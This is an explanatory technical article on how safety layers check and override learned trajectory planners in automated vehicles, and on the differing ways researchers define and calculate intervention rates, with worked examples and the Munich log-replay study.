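# Measuring how often safety layers override learned driving planners

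## What does a safety layer do, and when does it intervene?

A safety layer is software in an automated vehicle that checks each planned movement before the vehicle carries it out, and substitutes a different one if the check fails. Perception software first turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of nearby road users and a map of the lanes. A planner then proposes a trajectory, which is a path for the next few seconds and the speed at each point. If the trajectory passes the check, a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking, and the planner proposes a new one a fraction of a second later.

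In a learned planner, a neural network produces the trajectory, often after training on recordings of human drivers. Such networks improve with more data and handle situations that engineers would struggle to write rules for, but they also fail in odd ways. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained the planner in *SafetyNet* on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. In simulation, it cut corners too closely and steered past a bus as though every vehicle were the same size.

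A safety layer acts only on the network's output and does not change the network. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide the general design into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback controller that supplies a safe action, and a rule for switching between the network and the fallback. Usually, the vehicle executes the network's action when the margin is above a threshold, and otherwise executes the fallback's action, which does not depend on the network. The idea is older than neural planners. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened.

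Robotaxi companies disagree about how much of a safety layer they need. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks the trajectories of a generative model. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that purely end-to-end systems, single networks that turn sensor data into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety bar. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards end-to-end systems. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

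An intervention is any moment when the safety layer makes the vehicle execute something other than the learned planner's proposal. Engineers count interventions because a vehicle that avoids collisions only by stopping all the time is of little use. For this reason, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, want fallback frequency reported alongside the collision rate. The count also helps engineers evaluate the planner, since the network does less of the driving when the fallback takes over more often.

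### One checking cycle of a verified layer

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes a verified safety layer, meaning one whose check rests on a mathematical proof, and reports tests in a BMW 7-series. Each cycle has four steps, which together took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three of the driving experiments.

The layer begins each cycle by computing, for every road user the sensors have detected, a region that covers everywhere that road user could lawfully be at each future moment. Limits on motion keep these regions from covering the whole road. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff list four limits for vehicles: they have a maximum acceleration, they don't reverse in a lane, they don't speed up beyond a set maximum speed, and they change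 lanes only into one that runs in the same direction. When a road user breaks one of these rules, the layer drops that assumption for that road user alone, and the region grows.

Next the layer tests the proposal against the regions. Planners usually aim for a comfortable trajectory that avoids only the most likely motion of others, so a proposal that looks several seconds ahead will often run into a region somewhere. Rejecting it outright for that reason would leave the car stranded in dense traffic. The layer therefore measures how much of the beginning of the proposal is safe. Pek and Althoff call a state "invariably safe" if the vehicle can stay clear of every region from there on, without any time limit. The time-to-react is the latest moment along the proposal at which the car is still in such a state:

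t_TTR = sup { t ∈ [t₀, t_h] : x(t) ∈ S(t) }

Here t₀ is the present, t_h is the end of the proposal, x(t) is the state the car reaches at time t if it follows the proposal, and S(t) is the set of invariably safe states at that time. The part of the proposal before t_TTR is the safe part.

Computing S(t) exactly takes too long on the road, so the layer uses a smaller set that it can compute quickly. A state belongs to this smaller set if the car could stop behind the vehicle ahead even when that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, or if it could swerve into the next lane in time. For stopping, the required gap is

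d = v²/2a − w²/2b + vδ

where v and a are the automated car's speed and maximum braking, w and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the reaction time. This version applies when the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car behind it. Take a car at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) behind one at 10, with both able to brake at 5 m/s², and the reaction time of 0.3 seconds that Pek and Althoff used. The gap has to be 19.3 − 10.0 + 4.2, or about 13.5 metres.

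In the third step, the layer searches for a fail-safe trajectory that starts where the safe part ends. It first checks whether braking alone keeps the car out of every region. If not, it looks for a swerve into an adjacent lane or onto the shoulder. The trajectory must end in an invariably safe state, such as a standstill in a permitted place. Pek and Althoff keep the search fast by splitting it into two convex optimisation problems, one for speed and one for steering, which solvers can handle without getting stuck on a poor solution.

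If the search succeeds, the layer joins the safe part of the planner's proposal to the fail-safe trajectory and releases the result, and the car starts along the proposal. Normally, a later cycle verifies a newer proposal before the car reaches the fail-safe section, so the car never drives that section. If the search fails, the layer discards the new proposal and the car stays on the last trajectory that passed, following what remains of its safe part and then its fail-safe ending. A rejection therefore does not always cause immediate braking. The car returns to ordinary driving as soon as a new proposal passes.

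Pek and Althoff tested this with a deliberately bad planner. It chose random target speeds, weaved from side to side, and did not account for a foam car standing in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second. At the time-to-react, seven seconds in, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the foam car.

### Why a safe plan is always available, and when it is not

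The proof is by induction over cycles. The car starts at a standstill and stays there unless the first proposal passes, in which case it may drive it. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a verified trajectory. If the next proposal passes, the car has a new verified trajectory with its own fail-safe ending. If it doesn't, the car can follow the old trajectory to the end, which is still valid because the prediction behind it covered every lawful action other road users might have taken in the meantime.

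This argument does not depend on the quality of the planner. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports tests with machine-learned planners and with planners that actively ignore other traffic, and the car executed only safe trajectories in all of them. Pek and colleagues also propose keeping the last fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so that a computing fault need not leave the car without a safe trajectory.

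The safety argument depends on assumptions about the world. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to hidden road users, states two of them: the car starts in a safe state, and the predicted regions are either exact or too large. The second assumption requires the sensors to detect an obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. It also requires the car to brake and steer as its model predicts, or the layer to add a margin for the difference. More generally, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the model has to cover all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and that the method does not apply where no such model exists.

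The safety guarantee also depends on other people obeying the traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as everyone else behaves lawfully. Relaxing the assumptions about a driver who has just broken a rule helps from then on, but it does not fix a plan that already relied on the rule. Pek and Althoff also ignore vehicles following in the car's own lane when they plan a stop, because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance. A tailgater can therefore hit a car that has met every condition of its safety proof. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of fail-safe methods in general, since the emergency manoeuvre may itself trigger the collision.

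Krasowski and colleagues explain that, under these assumptions, the check never accepts an unsafe proposal but may reject a safe one. Every verified layer may therefore intervene unnecessarily, and can do so often when the regions are much larger than they need to be.

### Layers with a proof and layers without one

Many safety layers have no such proof. SafetyNet, for example, is a rule-based layer that rejects a trajectory if it demands too much acceleration, jerk or steering, runs a red light or a stop sign, violates right of way, or leaves the drivable surface. To check for collisions, it compares the planned positions with those that a prediction module forecasts for other road users, and it tests the following distance and the time to collision. When a trajectory fails, the layer generates several lane-following alternatives, including an emergency stop, and applies the same checks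 to them.

This layer differs from the Munich layer mostly in that collision check. A forecast can be wrong even when everybody drives lawfully. Vitelli and colleagues describe a simulated case in which the car had drifted close to the dividing line, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance. They attribute the remaining failures mostly to the layer not limiting how close the car could come to the lane boundary and not fully allowing for uncertainty about what others would do.

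Developers of both verified and rule-based layers use the word "verification", so the word doesn't distinguish the two kinds. In *Mosaic* (2026), a rule-based layer checks trajectories from a learned planner and a hand-written one, and brings the car to an emergency stop if both fail. That stop does not have to pass the check. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which also lacks a proof, accepts trajectories that reach a threshold on a driving score. If none does, the car brakes, and the paper says that this braking lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory. Pek and Althoff's layer, by contrast, verifies the fallback itself before the car moves. Waymo's post says that its onboard layer "verifies" trajectories but describes neither the checks nor any mathematical proof, so there is no basis for classing the layer as verified.

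A proof can also cover only requirements that engineers can state mathematically. Requirements for distance and braking are easy to state this way. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) recommends an independent verification module beside the planner, but it describes the judgements of vision-language models (networks that reason about images in words) as a major hurdle, because someone would first have to turn vague verbal rules into exact logic.

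### Three forms of intervention

Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods by what happens to an unsafe action, and the same division works for rule-based layers.

The simplest form of intervention is replacement, in which the layer discards the planner's proposal and the vehicle executes an action from another source. That action need not resemble the proposal. The fail-safe trajectory in the BMW is an example. In one experiment, the car was travelling at 12.56 metres per second when a simulated vehicle cut in from the next lane and braked hard. The car swerved onto the shoulder instead of following the planner's trajectory.

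With projection, the layer picks the action closest to the planner's proposal among those that pass the check. Krasowski and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2019) on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one in front. If the network there proposed accelerating at 1 m/s² and the check allowed at most 0.3 m/s², the car would accelerate at 0.3 m/s². SafetyNet does something similar with whole trajectories, executing the acceptable alternative closest to the network's own. Such an intervention may be tiny, but a simple count gives it the same weight as an emergency stop.

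With masking, the safety layer checks the possible actions first, and the planner chooses only from those that pass. In another cruise-control example from the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used theorem proving to establish which of a fixed list of actions were safe. Suppose a network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the check rules out accelerating. The other two probabilities are scaled up to 0.75 and 0.25, and the planner chooses between those two actions. The layer has removed the network's most probable action, but a count of rejected proposals would be zero because the planner never proposed it. Measuring the layer's influence requires recording what the network would have chosen without the mask.

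Some designs mix these forms. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a layer with safety guarantees sends the learned planner verified constraints, such as obstacle locations, and the planner replans within them. The fallback acts only if the new trajectory also fails.

### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

Log replay, one of the two main ways to count interventions without putting people at risk, runs the layer on a recorded drive. Pek and Althoff recorded four human drives in afternoon traffic along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites in and near Munich, and treated the driver's control input at each moment as the proposal. The traffic is real, but the layer's decisions can't change what happens next. If the driver follows too closely for four seconds, every check in that time may fail, whereas a layer in control of the car would have opened the gap after the first few failures. Because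 the proposals came from a person, the result also describes how a layer would respond to human driving, which may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a neural network.

In closed-loop simulation, each action the car takes affects the situations it meets next. Vitelli and colleagues started from 25-second recorded scenes, but the planner and the safety layer controlled the simulated car, and the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths while adjusting their speed to avoid it. An early intervention can therefore prevent or cause a later one, for example by leaving the car stopped in an awkward place.

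The weak point is the simulated traffic, whose reactions come from a model. Results on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from recorded scenes, give an idea of how much this matters. *Mosaic* reports that the original human trajectories, replayed exactly, score 93.53 there when the surrounding vehicles also follow the recording and 80.32 when those vehicles react.

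## How is an intervention rate calculated?

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the amount of driving. Researchers define both quantities differently, so the same drive can have a rate of 1% under one definition and 60% under another.

In the formulas below, a test consists of M runs, each a simulated scene or a recorded drive. Over all runs combined, the car drives for a time T and a distance D, and the safety layer makes N verification attempts.

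### Attempts, time, distance and runs

The share of verification attempts rejected is

R_attempt = N_rej / N

where N_rej is the number of attempts that fail. Only the result of each check matters here, so engineers can calculate this rate from log replay as well as from closed-loop simulation.

The share of driving time under the fallback is

R_time = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ) / T

where each t is the length of one period in which the fallback controller drives the car. The same formula works for people who correct a driver-assistance system. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the pedal intervention rate is the total duration of a driver's pedal interventions divided by the length of the drive.

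R_time can be lower or higher than R_attempt. A verified layer may reject several proposals in a row while the car is still following the safe part of an earlier one, which adds rejected attempts but no fallback time. But a layer that always completes an emergency stop may keep the fallback in control for seconds after a single rejection.

To count separate interventions, engineers treat each unbroken stretch of altered driving as one event, however many checks it spans. With n such events, the rate per kilometre is

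R_km = n / D

and its inverse is the average distance between interventions. This is probably closest to what a passenger would notice.

The share of runs with at least one intervention is

R_run = m / M

where m is the number of runs in which the layer intervened once or more. A run with one brief correction and a run with twenty emergency stops both add one to m. The result also depends on the length of the runs, since a longer run gives the layer more opportunities to intervene.

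### The size of the change

To capture size as well, engineers can compare what the planner proposed at each step, pᵢ, with what the vehicle executed, uᵢ:

S = (|u₁ − p₁| + |u₂ − p₂| + … + |u_N − p_N|) / N

Steps without an intervention add zero to the total correction size. Dividing this total by the number of altered steps, K, instead of the number of all steps, N, gives the average size of a correction when there is one. Multiplying that average by K/N, the share of steps altered, gives the average over all steps. Some researchers report K/N as the intervention rate.

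A safety layer can make smaller corrections without making them less often. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that considers the cost of its future corrections when choosing the current one. Over 100 collision-avoidance tests, its mean intervention effort was about 50% lower than a conventional filter's, but this doesn't show whether it also intervened less often.

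The size of an intervention is easy to define for a single control, such as acceleration, but harder for several. In a test on a real car with a human driver, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports the changes in steering and torque separately. The filter cut torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres as the car entered bends. Combining this with a change in steering angle would require choosing how to weigh degrees against newton-metres. For whole trajectories, engineers also have to decide whether to compare positions, speeds or accelerations, and how many seconds ahead to look.

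### One invented log, seven answers

The following invented log covers five runs, each 100 seconds and one kilometre long. The safety layer checks the planner's proposals ten times a second, which gives 5,000 checks over 500 seconds and 5 kilometres. If a small correction is enough, the layer trims the planner's acceleration. Otherwise, its fallback controller brakes. Once the controller has begun an emergency stop, it completes the stop even if later proposals pass.

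| Run | Rejected attempts | What the car did | Difference from the proposed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Accelerated slightly less than proposed for 4.0 s | 0.1 m/s² |
| 2 | 30 | Drove as proposed | None |
| 3 | 15 | Braked three times for 0.5 s, with 0.5 s between | 2 m/s² |
| 4 | 1 | Braked for 4.0 s, from 20 m/s to a standstill | 5 m/s² |
| 5 | 0 | Drove as proposed | None |

In run 2, the proposals failed the checks because of their later parts. The car was still following the safe part of an earlier proposal, which specified the same acceleration as the rejected ones, so the rejections did not affect its motion.

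For the size of the change, multiply each difference by its duration: 0.1 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.5 + 5 × 4.0 = 23.4. The log then gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts rejected | 86 / 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Share of time under the fallback | 5.5 s / 500 s | 1.1% |
| Share of steps altered | 95 / 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Separate interventions per kilometre | 5 / 5 km | 1.0 |
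| Share of runs with an intervention | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Mean change over all steps | 23.4 / 500 s | 0.047 m/s² |
| Mean change over altered steps | 23.4 / 9.5 s | 2.5 m/s² |

The emergency stop in run 4 accounts for one of the 86 rejected attempts but 85% of the total change in acceleration. The trim in run 1 accounts for nearly half of the rejected attempts but less than 2% of the change. An engineer trying to lower the rejection rate would start with run 1, which would barely change the ride for passengers.

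### Converting one rate into another

Some conversions need only a little extra information. The share of time under the fallback equals the number of fallback interventions per kilometre, times their average length, times the average speed:

R_time = R_km × t_mean × v

In the invented log, the fallback braked four times in five kilometres, or 0.8 times per kilometre, for 1.375 seconds on average, at an average speed of 0.01 kilometres per second. That gives 0.8 × 1.375 × 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%, as before. Multiplying a rate per kilometre by the average speed in kilometres per hour gives the rate per hour, so one intervention per kilometre at 36 km/h is 36 per hour.

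The share of runs affected cannot be calculated from the share of steps altered alone, because it also depends on how the altered steps are spread over the runs. If K steps are altered in a set of M runs of L steps each, the number of affected runs can be anywhere from K/L, rounded up, to the smaller of K and M. It is lowest when the altered steps are packed into as few runs as possible and highest when they are spread over as many as possible. In the log, 95 altered steps in five runs of 1,000 steps could have affected anywhere from one run to all five.

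### A real case: cruise control

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, report both kinds of rate for the same test. They put a safety layer around learned planners for adaptive cruise control that are frozen, meaning their networks no longer change after training. In simulation, the car follows a vehicle that brakes once, either to a lower speed or roughly to a standstill, and later speeds up again. In some tests the car is heavier or its throttle and brakes are weaker, which makes its motion harder for the layer to predict.

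Every 0.1 seconds, the layer predicts the next state using several models of the car. It requires a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, with a small margin for prediction error. If the proposal fails, the layer uses projection, and if that also fails, the fallback brakes as hard as the system allows.

One version of the layer went through 180 runs of 500 steps (50 seconds) each. The fallback ran in 1,224 of the 90,000 steps (1.4%) and at least once in 140 of the 180 runs (78%). In total, it braked for about two minutes in two and a half hours of driving, an average of just under a second per affected run.

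By the bounds above, the 1,224 fallback steps could have come from as few as 3 runs or from all 180. If every step had carried the same independent 1.4% risk, 99.9% of the runs would have included at least one fallback step. Only 78% did, because fallback steps tend to come in clusters, for example when the vehicle ahead brakes.

The share of steps that use the fallback is also easy to lower by adding quiet driving to each run. In this simulation, the vehicle ahead does all its braking and accelerating in the first 25 seconds and then holds its speed. If the fallback ran only in that period, cutting every run to 25 seconds would double the share of steps to 2.7% and leave the share of runs that use it at 78%.

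The 1.4% also leaves out every projection. In a larger comparison over 2,400 runs, Zhou and colleagues report projections and fallbacks separately, along with the mean size of the correction on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). For two of the layers, the results were:

| Measure | Adaptive layer | Robust layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps projected | 6.63% | 8.02% |
| Share of steps under the fallback | 0.95% | 0.73% |
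| Mean correction over all steps | 0.0183 | 0.0179 |

The adaptive layer intervenes less often than the other if the rate counts projections, and more often if it counts only emergency braking. It also changes the planner's actions slightly more in total. Which layer is less intrusive therefore depends on the measure.

### The survey's two definitions

Krasowski and colleagues compare replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. They plot an "intervention rate" for all three, but calculate it in two ways.

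For replacement and projection, it is the share of steps in a run in which the layer altered the network's action. For masking, it is a ratio of volumes:

R_mask = V_run / V_equilibrium

V_run is the volume of the set of actions that the layer can prove safe, averaged over the run. V_equilibrium is the volume of that set when the system is at rest in its target position. With two controls, as on the drone, the "volume" is an area. If the safe set covers 0.8 square units at rest and 0.6 on average during the run, the rate is 0.75.

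Counting altered steps is a poor way to measure intervention with this kind of masking. For continuous controls, the survey's method rescales the network's whole range of actions to fit inside the safe set. If actions run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, a choice of 0.2 becomes 0.1, although 0.2 was already safe. The mask alters nearly every action whenever the safe set is smaller than the full range, so the share of steps altered would be close to 100% even for a network that rarely chose unsafe actions.

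The two definitions are not comparable, and as written they run in opposite directions. A replacement layer that never restricts the network has a rate of 0, while a masking layer that allows as much freedom throughout the run as at rest has a rate of 1. The published results suggest that the survey actually reports one minus the ratio. Several networks with masking balanced the pendulum as well as unprotected networks, and their reported rate was 0.00. A well-balanced pendulum is nearly always close to rest, so the ratio should have been near 1.

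Reversing the ratio would fix its direction but not the larger problem, which is that the volume does not depend on which actions the network chooses. Suppose the safe set shrinks to half the size it has at rest, and the network would have chosen actions inside it anyway. The reversed ratio is 0.5, but a replacement layer would never intervene. If the safe set instead loses only a tenth of its volume, and the network chooses an action from that tenth at every step, the reversed ratio is 0.1, but the replacement layer would intervene every time.

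Driving adds another difficulty because a car in traffic has no obvious state of rest to use as the reference. If engineers record what the network would have chosen without the mask, they can instead calculate the share of those choices that would have failed the check. This share is directly comparable with the share of steps altered under replacement.

### Layers with several levels of response

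Counting interventions is harder when a safety layer has more than one level of response. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

In one *Synergistic Simplex* experiment, the learned planner missed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. An older design without the milder response braked to a stop and finished only one of ten runs. The new design mostly released the throttle and finished seven. A single count of both responses could give the two designs similar intervention rates despite this difference, so the paper reports how often the safety layer used each level of response.

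In a separate simulation, where the planner could replan before the fallback took over, 29 of 39 runs reached their destination. When replanning succeeds, the first proposal counts as a rejected attempt but not as an intervention, because the car executes the planner's own second proposal. The safety layer has still changed where the car goes, but only the count of rejected attempts includes this change.

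Rates for each level do not always add up to the total. The driver-assistance study above reports one rate for the pedals, one for changes to the set speed, and a combined rate for the time when either was active. If drivers used the pedals 6% of the time and a changed set speed 10% of the time, the combined rate could be from 10% to 16%, depending on the overlap.

### When two interventions are one

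In run 3 of the invented log, the fallback braked three times, with half-second gaps in between. A strict count gives three interventions, but a passenger would probably describe one jerky slowdown. Engineers can set a minimum gap and merge interventions that are closer together than that. A minimum gap of one second reduces the log's total from five interventions to three, and the rate from 1.0 to 0.6 per kilometre.

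An intervention rate can depend heavily on how fallback steps are grouped into interventions. In the cruise-control test, the 1,224 fallback steps in 140 runs could count as anywhere from 140 interventions, if the steps in each run were consecutive, to 1,224, if no two were adjacent. Over two and a half hours, that is between 56 and 490 interventions an hour. The grouping doesn't affect the share of steps or the share of runs with a fallback.

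### Numerical tolerance and failed solvers

Projection layers use a numerical solver, which may return 0.29999999 for a proposal of 0.3. To avoid counting this as an intervention, engineers need to ignore differences below some threshold. The threshold can also exclude real corrections from the count. With a threshold of 0.2 m/s² in the invented log, the trim in run 1 would no longer count. The share of steps altered would fall from 1.9% to 1.1%, and the share of runs with an altered step from 60% to 40%. The mean change over all steps would only fall from 0.047 to 0.046 m/s², so it is a useful check on the counts.

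Rounding errors can also cause interventions. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. The layer then has to reuse an earlier result or switch to a fail-safe controller, even though nothing in the system's surroundings has changed.

Zhou and colleagues reran their cruise-control test with extra logging to measure how often the solver missed an acceptable action. The car's motion was identical to the original run. In their model, braking harder never makes a prediction less safe, so if any action passes the check, full braking does too. Full braking failed the check in 812 of the 1,224 fallback steps, so no action could have passed in those steps. In the other 412, an acceptable action existed, but the solver failed to return one.

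A third of the emergency braking was due to the solver, not to a lack of safe options. Leaving those steps out would lower the rate from 1.4% to 0.9%. They belong in a count of what the car did, since it really braked, but they are poor evidence about the planner because a gentler correction might have been enough. Logging the reason for each fallback makes it possible to calculate both rates.

### Justified and unjustified interventions

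None of these rates show whether an intervention was necessary. An intervention is justified if carrying out the planner's proposal would have been unsafe, and unjustified if the situation was safe. The total n is the sum of n_j justified and n_u unjustified interventions, and each count can have its own rate per kilometre.

Engineers can separate justified from unjustified interventions by rerunning the simulation from the moment of each intervention with the safety layer switched off. Suppose they do this for the invented log, after merging the three brakings in run 3, and only run 4 ends in a collision. The log then has one justified intervention and two unjustified ones, or 0.2 and 0.4 per kilometre.

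Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, label actions by outcome. A simulated ball moves through a maze with a block in it, and the fallback is to brake. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows, and safe otherwise. They calculate the share of hazardous actions that a filter accepts and the share of safe actions that it refuses. Both shares are necessary, because a filter that accepts everything never refuses a safe action.

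At thresholds that let through about 2% of hazardous actions, one filter refused 30% of the safe actions and another refused 16%. These percentages are shares of the safe actions, not of the refusals. In the logged data, 16.8% of the actions were hazardous, so 1,000 actions would include 832 safe and 168 hazardous ones. The first filter would refuse about 250 of the safe actions and 165 of the hazardous ones, so 60% of its refusals would be unjustified. For the second filter, 45% would be.

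The share of refusals that are unjustified also depends on how common hazards are. If only one action in 1,000 were hazardous, which is closer to ordinary driving, the first filter would refuse about 300 safe actions for every hazardous one. Nearly all its interventions would then be unjustified, although the filter itself would be unchanged.

The intervention rate also depends on what counts as safe. Mootz and colleagues label an action as hazardous if braking would no longer have worked after it, even if the ball could have escaped by steering. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses a broader test. Its filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and samples many possible manoeuvres from there. It accepts the proposal if at least one of them is safe, and otherwise falls back on a stored safe manoeuvre.

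This filter can intervene unnecessarily if its samples miss every safe manoeuvre. Park and colleagues therefore set an upper limit, ε, on the probability of drawing a safe manoeuvre whenever the filter intervenes, and call a filter that meets this limit ε-restrictive. More samples make a smaller ε possible. If 5% of the possible manoeuvres were safe, 100 independent samples would miss all of them with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

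Interventions by a verified layer can also be judged either by what other road users did or by what they could lawfully have done. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h needs a gap of 13.5 metres to the slower vehicle ahead, so the layer intervenes if the gap is only 12 metres. The vehicle ahead usually does not brake hard, which makes the intervention unjustified in hindsight. Under the worst lawful case it was justified, because full braking by the vehicle ahead could have caused a collision.

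The choice between judging interventions in hindsight and judging them by the worst lawful case matters most in log replay of human driving. The recorded driver carried out every proposed action, so if the recording contains no accident, every intervention is unjustified in hindsight. Under the worst-case standard, an intervention is unjustified only if no lawful behaviour by other road users could have led to a collision. Such interventions can occur when the layer's predicted regions are too large or its solver fails.

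## How often would a verified layer intervene in recorded traffic?

Pek and Althoff's verified layer rejected 1.64% of the motions it checked on one recorded drive through Munich traffic. A person was driving and the layer had no control over the car, so the figure is easy to misread. Pek and Althoff describe their study as the first detailed assessment of how often such a layer would intervene.

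### The Munich drives

The 17-kilometre route between the two BMW sites includes town streets and country roads, with speed limits of 30 km/h and 100 km/h respectively. The driver has the right of way on most of it. Pek and Althoff's team drove it twice in each direction in a BMW 7-series on Wednesday 13 March 2019, between 1:30 and 5 pm. A drive took 23 minutes on average, at a mean speed of 12.3 metres per second (44 km/h). For safety reasons, they ran the layer on the recordings afterwards.

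The layer treated the driver's control input as the proposal and, at each check, searched for a five-second fail-safe trajectory in steps of 0.25 seconds. On average, predicting where other road users could go took 20.1 milliseconds and the search took 16.1 milliseconds, so the layer would have been fast enough to run in the car.

Pek and Althoff report only the drive with the most rejections. The layer made 6,157 verification attempts, found a fail-safe trajectory in 6,056 of them and failed in 101. The 1.64% is therefore the worst result from a small sample. They then examined the rejections by hand and sorted them by cause:

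| Cause | Rejected attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | **47** | **0.76%** |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | 0.42% |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | 0.29% |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | 0.05% |
| **Unjustified** | **54** | **0.88%** |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | 0.54% |
| Solver error | 14 | 0.23% |
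| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | 0.11% |

The largest group arose because the software had no rules about who goes first at a junction. In one case, the BMW began to turn right while an oncoming car was waiting to turn left into the same road. The layer had to allow for the possibility that the oncoming car might turn in front of the BMW, so it found no safe trajectory.

In the 14 solver errors, the situation was safe but the solver failed to find a trajectory. Pek and Althoff suspect numerical instability and inaccuracies in converting the problem from Python to the code that ran the solver. The seven map failures all came from one situation, in which a vehicle ahead turned into a parking area outside the map. The layer could no longer match the vehicle to a lane and assumed that it could drive anywhere.

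The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff argue that passengers would not immediately have noticed. That seems optimistic, because a 30% drop from 50 km/h in 1.75 seconds takes a deceleration of about 2.4 m/s², which most people would feel.

Their decision to count the 18 high-uncertainty cases as justified rejections is also open to dispute. They reason that a layer has to allow for whatever the sensors cannot settle. But the uncertainty was in the car's perception, and the road itself may have been clear. If all 18 cases were safe, the number of unjustified rejections would rise from 54 to 72, or 71% of the total.

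Pek and Althoff treat every rejection as the execution of a fail-safe trajectory. Some of the 101 rejections might not have changed the car's motion, so the car could have spent less than 1.64% of its driving time on fail-safe trajectories.

### A human driver in the planner's place

The rate measures how often the layer disagreed with a human driver, and only the 26 distance violations clearly resulted from how that person drove. A network that kept a longer gap would have avoided some of these, while one that cut corners, as SafetyNet's planner did, would have added other violations. The deliberately bad planner that Pek and Althoff used with the foam car would presumably have added many more. The 54 unjustified rejections came from the layer's rules, solver and map, and any planner would have had similar ones in the same situations.

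The layer also received a cruder proposal from the driver than it would from a planner. A planner's trajectory would include braking in two seconds for a queue ahead, but the current positions of the pedals and steering wheel don't show that a driver intends to do so.

The human baseline is a good test of the layer itself. Competent drivers in ordinary traffic seldom need correcting, so a layer that rejects much of what they do is either too cautious or faulty. The Munich layer accepted more than 98% of the driver's inputs, and engineers can use the list of causes to decide what to repair first. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since written precise rules for junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. If such rules removed all 33 right-of-way failures, 68 rejections would remain, or 1.1% of attempts.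 Repairing the solver and the map as well would leave the 47 justified rejections.

Engineers can also compare a learned planner with the baseline. Suppose a network drove the same route in similar traffic and the layer rejected 6% of its proposals. The layer's own faults and the difficulty of the route would explain perhaps one or two percentage points, and the rest would be due to the network or to situations it had created.

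### How log replay changes the count

Because the recorded car never reacts to a rejection, one hazard can cause many failed checks in a row. In the parking-area case, one vehicle caused seven rejections. At one check every 0.25 seconds, seven in a row would last 1.75 seconds, the same length as the longest unjustified intervention, although Pek and Althoff do not say that the two were the same event.

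The paper does not report how many separate situations produced the 101 rejections. Assuming at least one situation for each cause, and a single one for all seven map failures, there were between 6 and 95 situations, or 0.4 to 5.6 per kilometre over the 17 kilometres.

Replay can inflate the count of interventions when a driver follows another vehicle closely. Pek and Althoff list a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 4 m/s² for their own car and 5 m/s² for other vehicles. With these values, the stopping-distance formula requires a gap of 7.5 metres when both vehicles travel at 12.3 metres per second. If the driver keeps a gap of only 6 metres for five seconds, with no room to swerve, a replay that checks four times a second produces 20 rejections from this one episode.

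If the layer were in control, it would brake after the first rejection. Braking at 4 m/s² for a quarter of a second would lower the speed by 1 m/s. The required gap would fall to 4.2 metres and the actual gap would grow to 6.1 metres, so the next check would pass. The layer would therefore reject once, compared with 20 times in the replay. A planner that kept closing the gap would cause further rejections, but those would reflect the planner's own behaviour.

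Replay can also miss interventions. If the BMW had braked at a junction because of a missing priority rule, it might have lost its turn or forced the driver behind to brake, and either could have led to another intervention. The recording also contains only situations a human driver got into. A replay rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate on the road.

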